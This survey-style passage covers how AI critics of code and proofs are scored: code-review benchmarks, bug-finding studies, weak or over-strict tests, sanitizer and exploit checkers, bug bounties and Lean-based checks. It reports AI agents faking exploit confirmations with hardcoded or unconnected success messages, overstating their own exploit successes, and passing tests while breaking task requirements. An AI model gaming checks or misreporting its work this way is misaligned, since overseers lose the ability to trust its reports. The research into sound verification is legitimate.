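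Across six programming benchmarks, the coding model solved 48.3% of problems on average, compared with 44.9% for a model trained on tests alone. Fixing *ρ* at 1, so that the coder always trusted the critic, lowered the average to 46.0%. The critic scored a passing program higher than a failing one about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for an untrained critic. It also got better at naming the type of failure, but those types are symptoms, so a critic can correctly predict that a program will time out and still attribute the timeout to the wrong loop.

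Both methods need tests for every training problem. They also use the tests to define a flaw, so where the tests are wrong, the critic learns from wrong labels.

### Bugs that maintainers fixed

Most real software has no hidden test suite for the faults that a critic might report, but it does have a record of past bug fixes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to build CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contains a bug that people later confirmed by fixing it. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change. The rest were discovered afterwards, and the researchers traced each one through the version history to the pull request that introduced it. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found.

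The agents got the code as it stood at the time, with the later history removed, and were not told that it contained a bug. They ranked their findings by severity. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, reported 71.9% of the known bugs among its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. The Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on 800 similar tasks from two large private repositories, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

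In CRBugBench, three AI models decide whether a finding matches the known bug by comparing the two descriptions and voting, without running anything. Their verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on 40 reviews, and matching two descriptions is easier than judging an unfamiliar claim. But the score covers only the known bug. An agent's other four comments don't affect it, whether they describe real bugs that nobody has fixed or are nonsense.

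Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, gave agents the harder task of finding bugs anywhere in a project's code. They took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025, averaging 57,000 lines each, and collected the 2,457 bugs in that code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent given a whole project at once reported only a handful of bugs and found less than 1% of the fixed bugs, so the researchers divided the projects into 740 portions and had the agents examine each one separately.

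With this help, the best recall was 20.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, which reported 8,285 bugs. The best precision was 8.1%, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Models that reported more bugs found more of the reference set, but the share of their reports that matched it barely changed.

PROBE's recall is much lower than CRBugBench's mainly because the search is much larger. A typical change in CRBugBench has 189 altered lines and contains at least one bug. PROBE's precision is low because a finding counts as correct only if a maintainer happened to fix that bug within 18 months, and maintainers were still fixing old bugs when the period ended. From the pace of the fixes, Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers will have dealt with between about 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs after five to ten years. A critic that reported exactly those bugs would match only the 2,457 already fixed, so its precision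 would be between 26% and 47%.

The agents were well below even that ceiling, which could mean that they reported mostly false bugs. To check, the researchers had a panel of AI models judge 100 findings from each of nine models. The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched a known fix and 84% of those that didn't. About 7% of all findings matched the maintainers' record. If the panel is right, around 85% were real, so the record contained only roughly one real finding in twelve, which is too few to measure precision.

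The record of later bug fixes can't measure recall for every kind of bug, because maintainers and agents notice different things. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle some supported kind of input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that show up only in a particular environment or when a person looks at the output.

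The agents' findings overlapped far more with one another than with the maintainers'. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a reference bug that GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, but only a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found. Because of this overlap, a capture-recapture estimate of the remaining bugs based on two of these models would be far too low.

Paina and colleagues defend using the maintainers' record of fixes to judge which bugs matter. They argue that if maintainers had left bugs alone only for lack of time, those bugs would be of the same types as the ones they fixed, but the agents' findings are of different types. This would mean that most of what the agents report is true but of little interest to maintainers. That is a sensible complaint about a tool that sends maintainers thousands of reports, but it doesn't help settle whether a critic is right about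 a flaw that people can't confirm. A bug enters the record only after somebody has noticed it and understood it well enough to fix it, so a reference set of fixed bugs will contain few machine-only flaws, if any.

### How far the panel is a machine check

The 84% figure depends on the panel, which is partly an oracle and partly a group of reviewers. Paina and colleagues told every judge to demonstrate the bug on the frozen code, with an input that a real user might supply. Two models judged each finding first. If they disagreed, two stronger models judged it, and if those also disagreed, the finding counted as inconclusive and was left out of the percentage.

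A demonstration that makes the program crash or print a wrong total is a witness that anyone can rerun. But a model still has to judge whether the behaviour is wrong and whether a user could plausibly trigger it. If a function returns an odd result for a negative page number, it may have a bug, or it may never have been meant to accept negative numbers, and running the code doesn't show which. In PROBE, a panel of models made these judgements, and some of them were also bug finders, so a shared misconception could have affected both the finding and the judging.

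One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. On the 131 where both reached a conclusion, they agreed 93% of the time, which is good evidence that the panel's verdicts are close to those of a competent programmer. But the agreement rate excludes the other 49 findings, more than a quarter of the sample, because the researcher, the panel or both were unsure about them. Flaws that people can't confirm would be among those 49.

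A check of the reference set gave a worse result. A model with access to the project history reviewed all 2,457 bugs and rejected 8.5% of them as mistaken entries. A person independently rejected 12 in a sample of 100. The model had rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six bugs were on both lists, which is little better than chance. This review did not require demonstrations, and the bugs had a human fix on record. The panel's better agreement may be due in large part to the demonstrations. If so, the procedure's credibility comes from the part that a machine can repeat.

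### When a comment is worth making

A tool that reports thousands of true but minor bugs wastes its users' time. OpenAI faced this problem with the code reviewer that it built into Codex, and Trębacz and colleagues described its solution in December 2025. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

The formula multiplies the chance that the comment is right by the cost that fixing the bug would save, then subtracts the cost of checking the comment and the expected damage from a false alarm.

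Suppose the programmer needs 5 minutes to check the comment, a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes, and missing a real bug would mean losing 60 minutes later. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right, which is (5 + 10) / (60 + 10). If checking takes 40 minutes, the chance must be at least 71%. If checking takes longer than 60 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly right.

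The formula therefore favours flaws that people can verify quickly. Checking a machine-only flaw by hand could take unlimited time, so a reviewer tuned with the formula should not report one unless the bug would be extremely expensive. If a critic attaches a failing input, checking the flaw takes only as long as running the program.

OpenAI accepted lower recall from its code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a noisy reviewer. For the checks it uses while training models to write code, it instead chose to catch as many mistakes as possible, since false alarms in training don't waste a programmer's time. Those checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code lacks.

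In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Programmers thus found many comments worth acting on, but these figures don't reliably measure whether the comments were correct. A programmer may change sound code in response to a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one that is hard to follow.

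The company also measured how many known problems the reviewer found with a smaller budget of thinking time. An earlier version of the reviewer had flagged these problems, and people had confirmed them. Even a small budget recovered a large share of them, though results fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues concede that this test can't score new findings. That may leave out a lot, since most of the apparently real bugs in PROBE were new.

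### Tests that miss faults

Hidden tests can confirm a new finding only if they exercise the behaviour the critic complains about. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined 4,487 solutions by recent models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, and concluded that 34.4% of the solutions break a requirement of the task.

In one task, a program had to assign new values to part of a list. One model's solution overwrites entries while it is still reading them, so it fails when a list is assigned to itself in reverse order. It passed because the official tests did not include that case. Another task called for compressed snapshots, and the tests checked only that the compressed data was shorter than a baseline. One model's solution cut off the end of the data when it was too long, so it passed even though the result cannot be decompressed. A critique that pointed out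 either fault would have been correct, but scoring it against the official tests would have marked it as a false alarm.

An AI agent finds such cases by listing the requirements in the task description, looking for any that the solution seems to break, and writing a test for each. The new test must pass on the benchmark's reference solution and fail on the solution under review. A second model checks the test against the task description alone and rejects the test if passing it requires something that the task doesn't. This step is meant to prevent the mistake in c-CRAB's TextField case, where a solution could pass the test only by solving the problem in one particular way.

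| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Share that break a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The two benchmarks with the highest shares have tests that their builders wrote from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks take from old projects. Their tasks are also long, so they have more requirements that the tests might not cover.

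The exact shares depend on how strictly one reads a task description. Yao and colleagues also tried a procedure that takes less work, reusing each new test on every other solution to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 passing solutions, but the full audit agreed with only 49% of those rejections. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. When a description is vague, a program can fail a reproducible test without being wrong, as with the disputed programs in Dong's study. The broken snapshot is a fault on any reading, but other cases among the 34.4% may be less clear.

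Maintainers apply a broader standard than whether a patch passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these patches. A maintainer may reject a patch for poor style or for a fault, so these decisions don't show how many of the patches were incorrect.

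### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it warned that tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported problem. Human reviewers screened the collection to remove such cases, but many remained. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems in the collection that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions.

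That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the collection. The rate is probably lower among the problems that OpenAI did not audit, because OpenAI picked the problems that models failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions tends to make models fail. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page about SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes the audit, which found serious flaws in about 30% of the tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Some of the tests require a particular implementation. If about 30% of the tasks are flawed and the best models pass 80%,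 those models must be passing some of the flawed tasks.

Both kinds of defect distort a critic's score. Suppose the tests pass 100 of 500 flawed programs and fail 50 of 500 sound ones. A perfect critic flags exactly the 500 flawed programs. The tests fail 400 of these, so the critic's measured precision is 80%. The tests also fail 50 sound programs that the critic didn't flag, so its measured recall is 400 out of 450, or 89%. A critic that predicted the test results exactly would score 100% on both measures while being wrong about 150 programs.

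## Inputs that trigger the flaw: crashes and exploits

Whoever writes a hidden test has to know what the program should do, but a critic can prove some security flaws without that knowledge. No program should write outside the memory it has reserved, whatever its specification says, so a critic can prove this flaw by supplying an input that triggers it. Security researchers call such an input a proof of concept. Unlike the demonstrations in PROBE, it doesn't require a judge to decide whether the behaviour was wrong.

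### How a sanitizer confirms a memory error

OpenSC, a software library for smart cards, had a function that copied text of any length into a 32-byte space. The AI company Anthropic (2026) lists this flaw on a public dashboard of vulnerabilities that its models found. If the text is too long, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. The program may keep running with corrupted data, so an ordinary run may not reveal the problem. A sanitizer is a tool that adds checks to a program's memory accesses. At the first illegal access, it reports the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it.

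Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, built a verification server around such tools. AI agents had up to three hours to search a project for memory errors, and could submit an input file whenever they thought they had found one. The server handled each file as follows:

1. It copied the file into a fresh container, an isolated environment with no network access and with limits on memory and time.
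2. It ran the program, with sanitizers built in, on the file.
3. It told the agent whether the file had triggered an error, and how many different crashes the agent had produced so far. A timeout or a memory leak did not count.

After the session, a separate program replayed every saved input and counted only the crashes that happened again.

A single mistake can crash a program on thousands of different inputs, so the server gives each crash a signature made up of the sanitizer that reported the crash, the type of error and the three innermost function calls. Calls inside the sanitizer and the standard C library are excluded from those three, because crashes from many unrelated flaws pass through them. One finding on Anthropic's dashboard shows the problem with counting them. Its title places a flaw in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP at a line of the sanitizer's own code.

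Zhang and colleagues call their signature count a proxy for distinct vulnerabilities. A mistake that causes crashes in two different functions counts twice, while two mistakes with the same signature count once. The server also ignores the agent's explanation, so an agent that triggers a crash by luck gets the same credit as one that understood the flaw.

### How often real flaws get confirmed

In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) required a closer match between the crash and the claimed flaw. An input counts only if the sanitizer reports the right type of error at the expected place. To build the benchmark, they started with 898 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, all with sanitizer reports. AI agents rebuilt each vulnerable program, found or wrote an input that triggered the flaw, and prepared a patch. The sanitizer had to report an error on the vulnerable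 version and none on the patched one.

Only 200 of the 898 vulnerabilities made it through the pipeline. The agents built 81.7% of the programs and obtained a working input for 39.4% of those, which is about 32% of the original list. If a critic had reported exactly these 898 flaws and an experimenter had used this pipeline as the oracle, about two thirds of the critic's claims would have remained unconfirmed. People had already documented all of these flaws, so a missing witness does not refute a claim.

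Lee and colleagues then tested agents on the 200 confirmed cases. The best agent produced a working input for 18.0% of them when given the code, a description and the sanitizer's report. The best agent patched 34.0% when also given a working input. Both results come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Confirming a flaw still takes far more work than suspecting one. Zhang and colleagues analysed 300 sessions of agents running Qwen3.8-Flash, a 2026 model. The agents formed 9,551 hypotheses about flaws, started checking 7,301 and abandoned 4,576 of those checks without reaching a conclusion. Checking a hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming it. This ratio is inflated because the language model that sorted the steps counted ambiguous ones as checking.

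Verifying a bug is still easier than finding one when the critic has to supply an input that triggers it. The critic then does the difficult search, and submitting the input to the server takes only 10 to 30 seconds. If the critic supplies only a suspicion, whoever receives the report has to do the search.

### False claims that only the experimenter can refute

Zhang and colleagues built their server to test a defence against attackers who search code with AI. They inserted decoys, pieces of code that look vulnerable but can never run because no input satisfies the conditions guarding them.

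A miniature version of one such condition is met by any whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. Anyone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can prove that no such number exists, because a square divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, while 5 divided by 3 leaves 2. The real condition uses a number of about 617 digits in place of 21. Without its two prime factors, nobody knows a practical way to tell whether a solution exists. The defender keeps the factors secret and can use them to prove that the decoy is harmless.

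Adding five decoys to each project reduced the number of distinct crashes that agents found by 38.7% to 60.4%, depending on the model. Each of the five models ran only once on each version of the 70 test cases. When warned that the code might contain decoys, Qwen3.8-Flash still found 37.2% fewer crashes with decoys than it did with the same warning and no decoys.

Decoys could also help score critics. The experimenter can prove that a critic is wrong to report a decoy as a flaw, but an overseer without the factors can't. Experimenters could therefore use these false claims to test whether overseers accept critiques that they can't rule out. Zhang and colleagues did not run that experiment, and the decoys might be too easy to recognise as artificial. An agent examining OpenSC guessed almost immediately that somebody had planted the extra files, and decided to ignore them. Much later it reconsidered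 whether they were the intended targets, but dismissed them as "unfalsifiable".

### Flaws that do not crash the program

Sanitizers detect only some kinds of flaw. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in telnetd, a remote-login program. The program passed text from the remote user to the login routine without proper checks, which let an attacker skip the password. More than 212,000 devices on the internet were exposed. Sanitizers miss this flaw because the program never accessed memory illegally. For the same reason, they miss a bug that makes a website show one customer's records to another, or a shop apply a discount twice.

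A crash can also make a flaw look more serious than it is. A sanitizer confirms that a memory error exists, but not that it is dangerous. The test program may have privileges that no attacker would have, or the error may expose only a single useless byte.

Newer systems check what an attacker gains. In *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026), the checker plants random secrets in a running web application and tests whether an agent can obtain them. To show that outsiders can read private files, for example, the agent must return the contents of a planted file. For flaws that make the server send data elsewhere, the checker listens for a connection on a channel that the agent's machine can't reach, so the agent can't fake the connection. The system covers eight such effects, including reading or changing a database and gaining administrator rights.

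Shakevsky and colleagues use similar challenges. To check for a login flaw, they put a gatekeeper program in front of the protected pages. The gatekeeper releases a secret only if a request gets through without authentication. They also extend the crash check to logic errors by adding statements that stop the program being tested when it breaks a specified rule.

Both methods depend on someone specifying what the attacker must not be able to do. A checker can detect that a visitor reached a page, but not whether the page was meant to be private. Shakevsky and colleagues use language models to infer a system's security boundaries from its documentation, and then review the test environments by hand. If the documentation is vague about who may see a page, a successful proof may show only that the visitor did something permitted. There are also flaws that neither method can confirm, such as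 cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser.

Antiproof scanned 50 widely used projects and produced 17,574 candidate flaws. It triggered 1,212 of them in a test program and proved a gain for an attacker in 510 cases. For the FreeBSD operating system, it produced 3,828 candidates, triggered 180 and proved a gain for an attacker in 3 cases. The other candidates are unresolved.

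Oke and colleagues had agents judge their own exploits on a set of small web programs with known answers. Of the successes the agents declared, 42% were real for the full system and 19% for a simpler agent. With the independent checker, the figure was 100% by construction, because a success counted only if the checker confirmed it. The checker can still credit the wrong claim, because it detects that a secret leaked but not which flaw leaked it. An agent that describes one flaw and exploits another would therefore pass. When the target flaw is known, Oke and colleagues also require the request to match it.

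### Confirmations that confirm nothing

In the weakest checks, the critic writes the program that reports success. *POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. AI agents wrote programs to demonstrate each flaw. A program passed the first check if it finished normally and printed a success marker, which it was supposed to print only after verifying the flaw's effect. In some runs, it also had to reach a code location that the researchers' analysis tools had flagged as suspicious.

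In 338 runs, 116 programs passed. The researchers then recorded which lines of the real project each program had executed, and only 65 had reached the code known to be vulnerable. When success depended on the marker alone, 30 of 52 apparent successes were false. Adding the location requirement reduced that to 21 of 64 but made passing much harder.

Gezgin and colleagues read the failures and found several recurring types. Each calls for a different safeguard:

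| False confirmation | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded outcome | The program brought its own script engine and produced the expected result there | Require a random secret that only the real target holds |
| Re-created flaw | The program contained its own copy of an unsafe unpacking routine and attacked that | Record which lines of the real project ran |
| Unconnected success message | The program looked for a file, then reported success whether or not it existed | Ignore the message and let the checker inspect the result |
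| Harmless use | The program created the expected file through an ordinary, permitted call | Repeat the run on the patched version, where a real exploit should fail |

Zhang and colleagues' server avoids the first three problems because it accepts only an input file. The agent cannot submit code that imitates the target, and nothing the agent writes counts as evidence.

Even the count of 65 may be too high, since a program can reach the vulnerable code without exploiting it. Checking the executed lines requires knowing where the flaw is, and comparing versions requires a patch. An experimenter has neither when a critic reports a new flaw, which is when they most need the check. Planted secrets and independent checks of the result still work in that case.

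### Bug bounties and Anthropic's ledger

Companies and software projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The maintainers who receive the reports act as overseers, and AI has made it easy to send them convincing critiques. According to Oke and colleagues, about 20% of the reports to the bounty programme of curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, were faulty and AI-generated. These reports were fluent and plausible but lacked working evidence, and curl eventually closed the programme. In May 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub changed its own bounty rules to discourage low-effort reports and asked for proofs of concept that demonstrate a real security impact. Published warnings often lack proof too. From a sample, Oke and colleagues estimate that about half of the 1,560 reviewed advisories published in GitHub's database that month had none.

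In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Before disclosing a finding, Anthropic publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the report and its proof of concept. Once the details are public, anyone can use the hash to check that the company hasn't altered them since publishing it.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had reported 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% as real. The security company VulnCheck questioned this rate in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), because the ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix. That is reasonable for measuring precision, since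 a duplicate report is still true. A bigger limitation is that the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritized those that seemed most severe.

Far fewer flaws were fixed. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports another 4,866 that maintainers had received. By that count, about 4% of the reported flaws were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to the ledger's "fixed" label, which covers only 217 of the 629 patched flaws.

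VulnCheck judged that the programme was falling behind, with only 15 more findings marked as fixed between early September and early November. The longer trend is more favourable, as the share of reported flaws that were patched has roughly doubled since 22 May while the number of reports tripled. Dashboard text from that date, preserved by Openwall (2026), lists 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, or 6%. Neither share measures precision, because an unpatched flaw may be real and waiting for a busy volunteer. The outside firms also did not review 3,225 of the reports before they went out.

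curl's experience shows how much depends on what counts as correct. In an early batch of five Mythos findings, VulnCheck reports, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Of 34 later reports, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Precision on those 34 is therefore between 18% and 44%, depending on the last nine. That is far below 94.2%, but the outside firms asked whether a bug was real, while curl asked whether it was a vulnerability. A sanitizer can help to answer the firms' question, but not curl's.

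## Proof checkers

A proof assistant can sometimes show whether a critic is right that a step in a mathematical proof is wrong. Sanitizers and planted secrets don't help here because a flawed proof doesn't crash. People or AI models write the mathematics as code, and the proof assistant checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Researchers used one proof assistant, Isabelle, to check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Most experiments with critics use another, Lean.

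### What Lean checks

Every Lean proof begins with a formal statement of what it proves, and a small program called the kernel checks that this statement follows from its hypotheses. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the result depends on the kernel itself, the definitions, any imported results and the axioms. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the author meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that everything before and after the kernel's check needs some other kind of validation.

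Suppose a proof about whole numbers contains the step "since a² = b², it follows that a = b", and a critic flags it. An experimenter can settle the matter by proving the step's negation in Lean:

```
theorem step_is_false : ¬ ∀ a b : ℤ, a^2 = b^2 → a = b := by
  intro h
  have bad := h 1 (-1) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at bad
```

The first line states that the step does not hold for all integers a and b. The second assumes that it does. The third applies that assumption to 1 and −1, which have the same square, to get 1 = −1, and the last line derives a contradiction. Lean accepts the proof, so the critic was right.

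That conclusion depends on the translation. If the author had said earlier that a and b are positive, the step would be sound. A translator who left out that condition would have refuted something the author never claimed, and a false critique would count as true. A translator could just as easily make the opposite mistake by using ℕ (the natural numbers) in place of ℤ (the integers). ℕ has no negative numbers, so Lean can prove the step, and a true critique would count as false. The kernel would accept both proofs, so the oracle is reliable only if the formalization is faithful to the meaning of the original sentence.

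Now suppose that a and b are positive and someone tries to prove the step with `linarith`, a Lean command for linear arithmetic. The step is true, but `linarith` can't handle the squares, so the code doesn't compile. This shows only that one attempt at a proof failed, whereas a failing test supplies an input that demonstrates the bug. A proof checker establishes something about a statement only when it accepts a proof, so confirming a critic's claim that a step is false takes an accepted proof of the step's negation.

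Such a proof may not exist even when the critic has a point. The critic may rightly object that a step is unjustified, but if the step is true, Lean cannot prove its negation. Other claims stay open because nobody finds a proof either way. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) had language models attempt 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, and accepted a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%, on a budget of $50 each. On a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, with $200 each, the best model settled 44. Newer models would probably settle more, but experimenters who use this method should still expect many unresolved claims.

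### LeanPRM: training a critic on Lean's verdicts

Lean can also supply labels for training a critic that reads ordinary prose. In *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues used this method to train a critic, which they call a verifier, to label each step of a proof correct or incorrect. The training labels for such critics often come from people. One well-known collection, PRM800K, needed about 800,000 of them, and it covers short problems with a final answer, not open-ended proofs.

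For LeanPRM, a model received a theorem and wrote a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with Lean code that carried it out. The model wrote the whole proof in one pass without feedback from Lean, because feedback would have led it to repair its mistakes or give up. It was not told to make errors, so the flaws arose naturally.

Lean then ran the code. Every step before the first failure was labelled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". Because code can fail when the mathematics is right, a second model read the error message and classified the error as a fault in the code or in the mathematics. If it classified the error as a code fault, the model had one attempt to repair the code. It also discarded proofs whose prose and code did not match. After further filtering, the collection contained 10,634 proofs (6,370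 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 labelled steps.

The verifier learned by trial and error, with eight attempts at each proof and this reward:

r = 0.7·S + 0.3·V

*V* is 1 if the verifier's overall verdict on the proof is right and 0 otherwise. *S* scores the individual steps. For a sound proof, *S* is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, it is a product:

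S = C × I

*C* is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and *I* is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose the last two of six steps are incorrect and the verifier flags only the sixth. Then *C* = 1, *I* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.5, and since the overall verdict is right, *r* = 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because *S* is the product of *C* and *I*, giving every step of this proof the same label makes *S* = 0. The verifier then gets *r* = 0 if it approves every step and *r* = 0.3 if it flags every step, because only the second verdict is right.

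Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in this way. For comparison, they trained the same model on PRM800K's human labels, with the same method and the same number of updates. They tested both on 200 held-out proofs of their own (LeanPRM-Bench) and on four outside benchmarks, each with its own measure of accuracy:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
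|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The LeanPRM-Bench figures show the percentage of proofs in which the verifier labelled every step correctly. Those proofs come from the same procedure as the training data, so the outside benchmarks are better evidence. The Lean-trained verifier beat its rival on three of them but did clearly worse on ProcessBench, where it barely improved on the untrained model. ProcessBench uses short solutions like those in PRM800K. It also counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas Lean's labels are stricter. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this difference explains most of the gap, but they haven't tested it.

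The practical gain was small on hard problems. When the verifier chose one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels. Commercial models with no special training also beat the main verifier on three of the outside benchmarks. It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from Lean, because the researchers did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model.

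One proof shows what such a verifier can miss. One step equates two long algebraic expressions in a, b and c, "as can be checked by expanding both sides", but with a = b = 1 and c = 2, one side is 44 and the other is 47. Lean and all four commercial models in the study rejected the step, but a version of the verifier with longer training accepted the proof.

### How many of Lean's rejections were mistaken

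A step can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics, so the "incorrect" labels need checking. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 100 proofs, without their labels, to Claude Opus 5 and got 99 usable answers. Claude disagreed with the label on one of the 52 "correct" proofs. Of the 47 "incorrect" proofs, it found an error in 27 and no error in the other 20.

A second blind audit examined 30 flagged steps for each kind of error behind these labels. When the recorded cause was in the code, such as a Lean command that couldn't finish its task, the judge considered 77% to 93% of the steps sound. The researchers removed all proofs flagged for such causes from the collection.

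They kept the proofs whose recorded error was mathematical, but many of those labels were doubtful too. The audit covered the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds in inequalities. In each class, the judge considered 13 of the 30 flagged steps sound. The researchers think most of these steps were correct, but their code failed and the second model then misclassified them. These two classes make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If the judge is right, the first supposed error is a sound step in at least a fifth of all the remaining incorrect proofs.

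The judge is a language model and may have missed real errors, so the true share could be lower. Even so, a verifier trained on such labels may partly learn which steps tend to fail in Lean. That would raise its score on LeanPRM-Bench, whose labels have the same weakness, but not on benchmarks that people labelled.

### Tying a prose claim to a formal check

Most proofs that critics read have no Lean code attached, so somebody has to translate the disputed step into Lean. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two dangers. First, the translation may combine several steps. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a strong prover may show directly that c follows from a, and an error in either step goes unnoticed. Second, the translation may misstate the original step, for example by dropping a condition.

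FaithSieve therefore splits a proof into very small steps, selects the earliest suspicious ones and writes each as a separate claim in Lean. Before a Lean result can count, a language model scores the translation:

F = √(P × Q) × H

*P* measures the share of the original premises that the translation keeps, *Q* how well the conclusion matches, and *H* whether the statement as a whole has a problem such as a reversed implication. All three run from 0 to 1. In the example with positive a and b, the premises are a > 0, b > 0 and a² = b². A translation that keeps only a² = b² has a *P* of about 1/3, so *F* can't exceed 0.58. If the score is too low, the system rewrites the statement. Otherwise it tries to prove the claim, or its negation if the claim looks wrong. A timeout or a translation that never passes counts as inconclusive.

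Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory, each with a proof written by a model. The task was to name the first wrong step or declare the proof correct. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72.29% when it judged the proofs directly and on 81.43% with FaithSieve. When the researchers relaxed the faithfulness requirement, accuracy fell to 70.86%, slightly below the model's accuracy without Lean. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, most of the benefit came from splitting the proof. Reviewing small steps in prose raised its accuracy from 53.71% to 71.14%, and adding the formal checks raised it to 74.00%.

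*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks proofs with a language model instead of Lean. The model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary prose. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. The method caught an error in one olympiad proof, where a lemma established that a certain set can't contain both a number d and −d, and a later lemma used this as if all non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first claim but not the second.

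Pseudo-Formalization can handle research mathematics for which Lean's libraries lack the definitions. Barkallah and colleagues' tests included 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. At every level of precision, it found more errors than a model that read the whole proof at once. But its verdicts are still a model's judgments. It can make a better critic, but unlike FaithSieve it has no oracle that could score one. FaithSieve's oracle also depends partly on a model, which decides when the oracle's result counts.

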